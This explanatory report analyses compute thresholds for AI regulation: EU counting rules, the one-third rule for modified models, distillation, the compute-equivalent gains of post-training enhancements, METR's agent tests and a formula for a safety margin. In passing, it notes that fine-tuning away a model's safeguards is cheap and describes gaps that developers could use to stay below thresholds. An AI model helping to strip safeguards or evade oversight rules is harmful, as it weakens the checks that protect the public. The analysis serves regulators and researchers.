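It is also unclear whether training after release counts toward the threshold. Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also tells providers to keep tracking the total throughout that lifecycle. On its reading, a model released with 9×10^24 operations crosses the threshold if its provider later uses another 2×10^24 for reinforcement learning. A provider could cite the recital to argue that the later training doesn't count. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because the training makes the model more capable whether it happens before or after release.

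The count leaves out inference, and Ansari points out that all the existing thresholds do the same.

### How to estimate it, and how accurately

Providers can estimate the total using either method described earlier, from their chip use or, for ordinary large language models, from the 6ND formula (2ND for generating synthetic data). They can use different methods for different stages. Operations count equally at every level of numerical precision, so using less precise arithmetic, which chips can usually perform faster, does not reduce the total.

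The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30 percent, so a reported 9×10^25 could mean anything from 6.3×10^25 to 11.7×10^25. A provider that estimates 8×10^24 does not have to notify the Commission, even though the true figure could be 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the permitted error. Developers should be able to do better because they have their own records, but a developer whose model is near 10^25 has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lower number.

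The allowance covers only measurement error. The guidelines do not lower the threshold or have providers add to their totals to allow for techniques not yet invented.

### When another company modifies the model

Many European companies do not train models from the beginning but adapt existing ones. The Act says that modification can produce a new model, without saying when the company responsible becomes its provider. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses compute:

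operations used for the modification > 1/3 × operations used for the original model

For the invented model, the limit is a third of 9×10^25, or 3×10^25 operations. An outside company that trains it further with 3.5×10^25 operations adds 39 percent to the original compute and becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original is in the upper level, the Commission presumes that the new version is too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, though its technical documentation has to cover only the modification.

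This result depends on the original model's total training compute. If every stage of the original training had used a fifth more compute, the total would be 10.8×10^25 operations and the limit 3.6×10^25. The same company could then do the same training without taking on new duties.

Outside companies often cannot find out how much compute the original model used. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines tell them to use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations, which is one-ninth of the true limit for the invented model. A company that added 4×10^24 operations to that model would take on a provider's legal duties if the original developer kept its compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

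The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer added the same 3.5×10^25 operations, the Commission would treat the result as the same model, with a total of 12.5×10^25 operations, and the developer's existing duties would continue. It can be hard to tell who is modifying a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

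The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same text takes more operations for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But a third is a lot of training. For the invented model, it is 3×10^25 operations, enough for ten trillion additional tokens, half as many as in pre-training. At the price Clark gives, this would cost about $21 million, not counting failed runs. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". According to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the limit, and the rule is mainly forward-looking.

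### What the one-third rule misses

The rule works best for modifications that resemble a second round of pre-training, such as using a huge collection of text to teach a model a new field or several new languages. In those cases, compute is a reasonable guide to how much the model has changed.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to improvements that take little compute, whose benefit Heim and Koessler's sources put at the equivalent of up to five to twenty times the training compute. A 2025 newsletter article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This took about a fifth as many operations as the base model's pre-training. DeepSeek was improving its own model, so the rule would not have applied,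 but an outside company could have made the same improvement without becoming a provider. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, which can cost a few hundred dollars, is even further below the limit.

The Commission's justification is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own assessment. That division of work is sensible for familiar modifications, but whether a change is foreseeable depends more on how new the technique is than on how much compute it takes. A provider that assessed its model before anyone discovered a powerful training method that needs little compute could not have allowed for that method's effects.

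The Act does require the original provider to keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, so the provider should repeat the assessment when such a method appears. It can then restrict access if the model runs on its own computers. If it has published the weights, it can do very little about copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission could also hold the outside company responsible, because one third is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. A company that greatly improves a model using 5 percent of the original compute arguably meets that test. But a company far below one third has little reason to check, and the Commission is unlikely to hear about the modification unless something goes wrong.

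The rule also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2×10^24 more. The modified model's total is 1.1×10^25, because the guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a developer starts from. But the second company does not become a provider, because it added only 22 percent of the original compute, which is less than a third, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. On a literal reading, neither has to notify the Commission. The gap exists for any original model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations, because adding a third more compute is enough to take it past the threshold.

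The EU rules treat larger additions more clearly than the American executive order or SB 1047 did. If the second company added 4×10^24 operations, it would become a provider, and its model, with a total of 1.3×10^25, would fall in the upper level.

### Seven principles for counting

A few months before the guidelines appeared, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed seven principles for rules of this kind in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They worried mainly that developers would move work into activities the law did not count. They criticized the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending a count that leaves out discarded versions of a model and much of the work around the final training run. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow count. Casper and colleagues have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns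 for stricter AI regulation. It employs Schreier and funded Casper's and Bailey's fellowships.

The guidelines follow some of the principles and depart from others.

| Casper and colleagues' principle | The Commission's approach |
|---|---|
| Count everything spent on a project, including teacher models and discarded versions | Partly: discarded synthetic data counts, but training a teacher and failed experiments do not |
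| Leave out open resources obtained free from others | Public synthetic data is exempt, but the compute behind open weights counts |
| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Tests are exempt, but safety fine-tuning counts because it updates the parameters |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Yes, within 30 percent |
| Require an itemized report that regulators can audit | A total to two significant figures and a description of the method |
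| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | Compute only |
| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly | The Commission can change both but has no timetable |

On open resources, Casper and colleagues suggest an exception that the Commission would do well to adopt. A developer would still have to count the compute used to create a resource if it had released that resource itself within, say, six months before starting on a new model. This would remove most of the advantage of publishing synthetic data to get below the threshold.

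Casper and colleagues want a model to be covered if it exceeds either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, whereas SB 1047 required it to exceed both. A developer that replaces machine-written training data with human-written data reduces its compute but raises its costs, so it might still exceed the cost threshold. They also want developers to itemize their reports, because some activities will always be hard to classify. A regulator could see from an itemized list what a developer had left out, but could learn very little from a single total given to two significant figures.

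The exemption for safety work would make little difference near these thresholds, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests usually takes a tiny share of the total compute. It would also be hard to police, because developers could present ordinary improvements as safety work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would require developers to justify each exemption.

### Distillation and borrowed capability

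The most important disagreement is over teacher models. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. At Clark's prices, that would pay for fewer than 10^25 operations. They write that the model owed much of its ability to distillation from the more powerful DeepSeek-R1, and that the reported figure excluded the cost of training R1.

Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers make the same point more generally. When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so a simple total was a reasonable guide to capability. Distillation weakens that connection. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Meta later used distillation to train the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Google DeepMind trains models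 that the Act regulates, so its staff are not neutral, but Casper and colleagues, who want stricter counting, agree with them on this point.

The counting rule can make a large difference to a model's total. Suppose the developer of the invented model uses it to teach a student with 50 billion parameters, and both models process the same 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6×10^24 operations. Running the teacher to produce the outputs the student imitates takes another 2×10^25, because the teacher has ten times as many parameters.

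| What the count includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 6×10^24 |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 2.6×10^25 |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 1.16×10^26 |

The guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher but do not mention the compute used to generate its outputs. Under the general rule, the latter should count because the outputs contribute to the student's capabilities, which puts the student above 10^25 operations. A developer that read the exemption more broadly would count only 6×10^24 and would not notify the Commission. The Commission could remove this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the guidelines.

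Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's entire training compute, but this would put every student of a large teacher above the threshold, including a one-billion-parameter student that could never match the most advanced models. The Commission can also reply that it already regulates the teacher, but this reply fails if the developer never offers the teacher in the EU. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if its developer uses it internally in ways that are essential to a product, but it is unclear whether teaching a student qualifies. Neither a full count nor a narrow one measures how much ability the student has gained, so the full count is too high for weak students and the narrow count is too low for strong ones.

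Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating it for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as many operations as pre-training the model, a share that has been described as an extreme case. The Act counts the operations used to generate the data, but the guidelines do not require anyone to count those used to train GPT-4o, the stronger OpenAI model that generated it. A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how many operations the seller used. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the number from the price.

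Developers also use models to build the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning, as Moonshot AI did for its model Kimi K2. Even if regulators counted all of this compute, the total would give every operation equal weight, although an operation spent training a model to reason can add far more capability than one more operation of pre-training. Epoch AI and its co-writers therefore doubt that regular changes to the threshold will be enough. They suggest research into better measures of compute, more evaluations of what models can do, and rules for whole companies or particular uses of AI. They still see some value in using compute to decide which models to examine.

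### Proposals from the Joint Research Centre

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published more ambitious ideas than those in the guidelines. It brought together outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and the European Commission (2025) says their work informed the guidelines. In October 2025 the Centre announced a series of six reports by these experts, which do not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

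Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing between reviews whether it still picks out the right models. This would add a timetable to the Commission's power under Article 51(3), which currently has none. They also discuss how regulators could check developers' reports and detect hidden training runs by comparing estimates made by different methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Such checks matter because the guidelines rely heavily on each provider's own estimate.

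Another report in the series offers a framework for using changes in a modified model's behavior to decide whether it counts as a new model. This would address the main weakness of the one-third rule, because tests would detect a large gain from a small amount of training. But someone would have to test the model after each modification, including many harmless ones by small companies, and the reason for using compute was to spare those companies that work.

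## The 2023 study that measured post-training gains in compute

Most estimates of how far a model can improve after pre-training go back to one survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It examined fourteen inexpensive post-training enhancements, such as giving a finished model a web browser or having it write out its reasoning. It also introduced a way to compare them, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement. The figure of five to twenty that Heim and Koessler cite comes from this survey.

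Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. The estimates are therefore rough, and some are probably wrong by a lot. Their definition has held up better, and later researchers still use it.

### Reading a gain off a performance curve

Enhancements are hard to compare because they improve different things. It isn't obvious whether a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is a bigger advance than a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Estimating how much extra pre-training would have produced each gain puts both on the same scale.

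Let P(C) be the score of an ordinary model trained with C operations, and P*(C) the score of the same model with an enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

P(k × C) = P*(C)

The product k × C is the enhanced model's equivalent pre-training compute. The definition assumes that developers divide compute between model size and data well enough that C is the least compute that could reach the score P(C).

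Suppose ordinary models gain 10 points on a test with every tenfold increase in compute, and the invented model scores 50 percent on it.

| Pre-training operations | Score without the enhancement |
|---|---|
| 6×10^25 (the invented model) | 50% |
| 1.2×10^26 | 53% |
| 3×10^26 | 57% |
| 6×10^26 | 60% |

If the invented model scores 57 percent once it can use a new tool, it matches an ordinary model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and k is 5. When scores rise along a straight line like this one, the general formula is

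k = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase in compute)

The gain depends on the slope of the line as well as the size of the improvement. On a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, the same 7-point improvement gives k = 10^1.4, or about 25. An enhancement can therefore have a large gain because it raises the score a lot or because extra pre-training raises the score on that test only a little.

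Published papers rarely test enough models to draw such a curve. Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger ordinary one, which gives a minimum for k. For example, Toolformer, a model that can use several software tools, beat GPT-3 even though it took about 1.5×10^22 operations to train and GPT-3 took 3.1×10^23. The gain was therefore more than 20.

### Five kinds of enhancement

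Toolformer belongs to the **tools** group, the first of the survey's five. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The gain of more than 20 applies to tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it could call a translation system, so k was about 1 for that task.

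**Prompting** changes only the text that a model receives. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model reasons the same way before answering. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train, and k was about 9.

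**Agent software**, often called scaffolding, runs a model repeatedly and lets it act on the results. The model might write code, run it, read the error message and try again. One such program, LATS, explores many possible actions as branches of a tree and pursues the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but outside estimates put GPT-4's at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so k is more than 10.

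A model can also write several answers and submit the best, which requires a way of **choosing among answers**. One method is to fine-tune a copy of the model as a verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. With a verifier picking from 100 attempts at each GSM8K problem, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain of more than 26. Developers later improved the verifier by having people check every step of a solution during training, not only the final answer. That added 8 points on a mathematics test where 200 times as much pre-training added 20, so the further gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

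The last group is **better training data**. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, using a cleaning method that kept the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, so k was more than 67. On GSM8K, k was only about 5. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, had the survey's largest reported gain, more than 3,900. That figure is based on how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what the training optimized. InstructGPT gained little or nothing on many standard language tests.

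### What the enhancements cost

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute a developer uses for one-time fine-tuning and the extra compute the model uses each time it answers.

| Enhancement | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | About 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10 times |
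| LATS | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva's fine-tuning | About 5 to more than 67 | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | None to more than 3,900 | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the survey, puts the one-time cost below 10 percent of pre-training in every case and often below 0.1 percent. It says that most enhancements leave running costs unchanged, while some raise them up to about 100 times. (The verifier exceeds even that, presumably because the system has to write 100 solutions and then rate each one.)

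An enhancement that used 0.1 percent of the hypothetical model's pre-training compute would take 6×10^22 operations and cost about $42,000 at Clark's price. It would raise the model's total compute from 9×10^25 to 9.006×10^25 operations. An outside company could use 500 times as much compute as this before it reached the European Commission's one-third limit.

High running costs are less of an obstacle to misuse than to large-scale commercial use. A company with millions of users would face much higher costs if each answer took 100 times as much computation, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer can easily afford it. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people can extend a frontier model's abilities through enhancements than can afford to pre-train one.

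The survey leaves out human labor, which is sometimes the main expense. People had to label 800,000 reasoning steps for the improved verifier, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds per step.

### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate but considered them informative as a group. However, several of the errors push the results upward, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the estimates share. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is flattering. Where a paper offered several valid comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain.

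Poorly trained comparison models can also inflate the estimated gain. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than a model with its compute should have been, and easier for the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting to match. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate using Anthropic models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight tests the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far below the original 9. Most of these tests involved less mathematics, which explains part of the drop. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

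Even an accurately measured gain applies only to the task it was measured on. Pre-training improves a model at almost everything, while learning to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Minerva's gain of more than 67 on MATH does not make it equal overall to a model with 67 times its compute. Heim and Koessler think enhancements are unlikely to lift a model to the level of one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. That seems right for general ability, but it is less reassuring for a narrow skill such as planning a chemical synthesis, where improvement in that skill alone could be enough to cause harm.

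The measured gains also depend on the baseline. Researchers first tested chain-of-thought reasoning and training on human preferences as additions to a raw model, but developers now routinely use both to prepare models for release. Adding them to a current product should therefore yield a much smaller gain than the survey lists. The improved verifier's factor of 8 is more relevant to future gains because its baseline already included a verifier.

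For the largest models, there is often no ordinary model to compare with. Finding k for the invented model requires the score of an ordinary model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and there may not be one. An analyst then has to extrapolate from the existing data. Davidson and colleagues did this for Minerva with a straight line and got a gain of 1,700 on MATH, which rose to 1.2 million when the model also submitted the most common of many answers. They called some of these results implausibly high. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that a very large gain may refer to a purely fictional training run, because there is not enough data to pre-train a model at that scale.

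Some tasks have no curve because a language model without extra software cannot do them, however much compute went into training it. Browsing the web and running a program are examples. If an agent succeeds at such a task half the time, no value of k makes the two sides of the definition equal. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimates for most of the agents they reviewed, although agents are among the enhancements most likely to matter for safety.

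### Why gains do not simply multiply

Developers normally use several enhancements together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would usually be much lower than the product of the individual gains (30 for two enhancements with gains of 5 and 6), because different enhancements often fix the same weakness. They had too little data to check this.

The study's Minerva estimates show how unpredictable combined gains are. Majority voting, which submits the model's most common answer, raised the fine-tuning gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 5 to 12 on a set of science questions. On MATH, it multiplied the estimated gain by about 700. Some of that spread surely comes from the straight-line assumption, but there is clearly no single factor for voting that an analyst could multiply by the factor for fine-tuning.

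Better evidence comes from pre-training, where researchers can run controlled experiments on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. The researchers also reversed four later refinements to the Transformer. The individual effects multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together made a difference of only 1.33.

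They suggest that parts of a modern system are adapted to one another, so replacing one part with its older version lowers performance disproportionately, like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Researchers who measure each part this way will overestimate its contribution. The same could happen with post-training, though nobody has done an equally careful experiment on it.

### METR's test of agents

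Ordinary models cannot do agents' tasks, so METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave every model agent software and measured how often each combination succeeded. The models included a version of GPT-4 that had received only pre-training.

The test had 195 tasks in twelve groups. Agents had to build a simple web server, repair a faulty computer system, answer science questions using the web, or keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. None of the tasks was meant to be dangerous. METR hoped improvements on them would indicate how much dangerous abilities might improve.

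With the simplest software, GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks before post-training. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent. METR then worked extensively on better prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate from 30 to 38 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

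OpenAI's post-training therefore helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. If GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ratio Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-3.5, the gain was very roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. METR did not make this conversion, and the compute used for both models is secret.

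METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, outsiders will struggle to improve it dramatically. If so, a regulator could learn most of what it needs by testing the finished product. But the evidence was limited, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service and left many obvious techniques untried. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so it may have overstated the gains from OpenAI's post-training.

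Later results make the conclusion look too optimistic, at least for programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fully post-trained model, solved 33 percent of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation (work to bring out a model's full abilities) and 62.2 percent with more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, lists scores for the same model from 33.6 to 53.6 percent, depending on which program ran it. Programs with more features did not reliably score higher, and METR had also found that two popular open-source agents did worse than its own simplest one.

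These comparisons are in percentage points. Converting them to compute-equivalent gains would require scores from a series of models that differ only in pre-training.

### Gains that change with scale

So far, k has been a single number for each enhancement and task. For techniques that researchers call scale-dependent, k changes with the amount of training compute, so a measurement on a small model can be badly wrong for a large one. Tom Davidson, the survey's first author, imagines a network design with a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026).

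Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, none with more than about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss fell with compute to the power 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives

k(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

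where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute thus nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. On the fitted curves, the gain is 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level, which an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach.

Most of the other changes gave about the same gain at every size they tested. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters, while published gains for techniques that need large amounts of compute range from 10 to 50 or more.

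The small experiments are better evidence that the gains depend on scale than they are for any particular figure for today's models. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, far beyond their training runs, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

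When k varies with scale, even its definition becomes ambiguous, as Davidson and colleagues noticed in 2023. Suppose that on the earlier test, where ordinary models gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, enhanced models gain 15. At 6×10^25 operations, the ordinary model scores 50 percent and the enhanced one 57. An ordinary model needs 5 times as much compute to reach 57 percent, but an enhanced model can reach 50 percent with 2×10^25 operations, which is 2.9 times less. Both numbers are correct, but a regulator deciding how far to lower a threshold needs the second, because it shows how much less compute a model now needs to reach a given level.

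The baseline can determine whether there seems to be progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' gain over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x if mixture-of-experts designs have a constant advantage. Forethought doubts that assumption in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing studies that found advantages of 7x and 20x, growing with compute.

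All these experiments concern pre-training. Forethought, a research organization, reports that nobody has produced a comparable curve for reinforcement learning or other post-training methods, though it expects many of them to depend strongly on scale. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a weak model may produce almost none. Davidson and colleagues noted that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools and that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total compute for one model grew. That model had only 20 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

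For agent software, the evidence points both ways. The survey that found a 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a range of only 73.2 to 77.6 percent for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. High scores leave less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. Between the worst and best programs, the odds of solving a problem rose by a factor of 2.3 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer ones. (The survey compared fewer programs for the newer models, which also narrows the range.)

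Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of tasks with one agent program and 34 percent with another. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 percent. The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that, among ten models compared, the more capable ones benefited less from agent software when repairing specific faults, but more in open-ended programming. If that pattern holds, tests on short, well-defined tasks will understate what better software could do for a strong model.

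### Later estimates and the missing trend

The survey covers techniques from 2023 or earlier. The most prominent later estimate comes from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which put the compute gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning at about 10 times on science and mathematics tests, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times.

Allowing for future improvements also requires knowing how quickly k grows. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risks, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a forecast in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well enhancements combine and for direct measurements of dangerous abilities, which would avoid relying on k.

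Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a much broader guess, that better algorithms and data, including those used in post-training, reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Too little public data exists to estimate the trend for post-training separately. Many of these improvements require a new pre-training run, so they can't improve an existing model. But if post-training alone produced even a twofold gain in a year, the invented model's equivalent pre-training compute would rise from 6×10^25 to 1.2×10^26.

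## The proposal for a safety margin in equivalent pre-training compute

None of the laws described so far lowers its threshold to allow for techniques not yet invented. In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could do so. A regulator would work out how much pre-training compute makes a model worrying with today's techniques, then set the legal threshold about ten times lower. Their paper covers the idea in a few paragraphs and gives no formula, but one is easy to write, and it shows how much a regulator would have to guess.

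### A buffer for unknown techniques

Heim and Koessler argue that because people use finished systems rather than raw models, a regulator deciding whether 10^25 operations is a worrying amount should look at ChatGPT instead of the pre-trained version of GPT-4 behind it. On this view, a threshold of 10^25 made sense in 2024 if systems built on GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra already deserved oversight, and 10^26 made sense if no existing system was worrying, even with every known enhancement.

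The proposal would account for post-training enhancements by lowering the threshold rather than adding to a model's operation count, because an enhancement can multiply the model's equivalent pre-training compute while barely changing that count. Only the model's pre-training compute would then be compared with the threshold.

Assessing finished systems accounts for existing post-training techniques. To account for future ones, the proposal adds a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" in equivalent pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar "safety buffer" in 2023 for developers' own safety policies.

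This advice is in some tension with Heim and Koessler's recommendation elsewhere in the paper against using effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) in regulation. They recommend against it because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to base it on, or when in a model's life to measure it. Equivalent pre-training compute has the same problems, but a buffer tolerates imprecision better because the regulator would make one rough conversion when setting the threshold, and developers would still report ordinary operations.

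### Rankings and absolute ability

Heim and Koessler doubt that enhancements will let a model skip several generations of scaling, so they presumably think a buffer of about tenfold is enough. They also expect enhancements to improve the capabilities of all models more than they change how the models rank.

Suppose a new technique multiplies every model's equivalent compute by 5. The hypothetical model's equivalent compute rises from 6×10^25 to 3×10^26, and that of a model with ten times the compute rises from 6×10^26 to 3×10^27. Both become more capable, but the larger one still has ten times the equivalent compute. If the technique works better on larger models, as some do, the gap widens.

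This is a good argument if the regulator wants to examine the most advanced models at any given time, because the same models stay at the top and the threshold needs little or no buffer. It doesn't apply if the regulator wants to find every model that can help someone make a weapon. If that ability takes 2×10^26 operations with today's techniques, the hypothetical model will have it once the new technique arrives, however far ahead the larger model is. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, while the 2023 executive order listed particular dangerous abilities. A buffer was therefore more important for the American threshold, which didn't have one.

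The ranking of models can also change if only some developers have a technique. To catch up with a model that has ten times its compute, the hypothetical model needs enhancements with ten times the gain of the other model's. This is possible on particular tasks, since Davidson and colleagues found typical gains of 5 to 30 times on relevant tests in their survey.

Newer evidence on one enhancement, letting a model reason for longer, partly supports Heim and Koessler. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' published test scores with the number of tokens they used. Scores rose with more tokens but leveled off, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To score 70 percent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while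 models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. This is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4 orders of magnitude.

There seems to be a limit, but longer reasoning still made up for roughly a tenfold difference in training compute, which is all of Heim and Koessler's buffer. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model writes many answers and a filter picks the best, so the true limit may be higher.

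### Deriving the threshold

Let D be the pre-training compute at which models become dangerous with today's techniques. Let G be the further gain that new enhancements will bring before the regulator next revises the threshold. By then, a model pre-trained with C operations will perform like a model with G × C operations does today. It stays below the dangerous level as long as

G × C < D

so the threshold T should be

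T = D / G

Suppose that D is 10^27 operations.

| Expected gain G | Threshold | Invented model (6×10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new techniques) | 10^27 | Not covered |
| 10 | 10^26 | Not covered |
| 30 | About 3×10^25 | Covered |
| 100 | 10^25 | Covered |

The same belief about danger can therefore justify either the American number or the European one. Two regulators could agree exactly on which systems are dangerous today and still choose thresholds ten times apart, because they expect different things from the next few years of research. (There is no sign that lawmakers reasoned this way.)

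A regulator could make the margin too wide in two ways. The first is to include in G the fivefold to twentyfold gains that Heim and Koessler cite. Those gains come from techniques that already exist, and D already includes them because it describes finished systems, so the regulator would count them twice. The second is to measure G on the largest models instead of models near the threshold. If enhancements help large models more, that figure will be too high for the smaller models that the margin is supposed to catch.

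### How long the margin has to last

G depends on how long the threshold stays in force. If new enhancements add r orders of magnitude a year and t years pass before the next threshold applies, then

G = 10^(r × t)

At a tenfold gain each year (r = 1), G is about 3 after six months, 10 after a year and 100 after two years. The time t runs until the new threshold takes effect, not just until the review begins. If a regulator reviews the threshold every year and each change takes six months to become law, t is a year and a half and G is about 30.

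The regulator also has to decide how cautious to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that G will stay below 10 and a 10 percent chance that G will exceed 30. If it set the threshold at 10^26, based on the median, there would be a 50 percent chance that models just below the threshold become dangerous before the next revision. Lowering the threshold to about 3×10^25, based on a G of 30, would reduce that chance to 10 percent.

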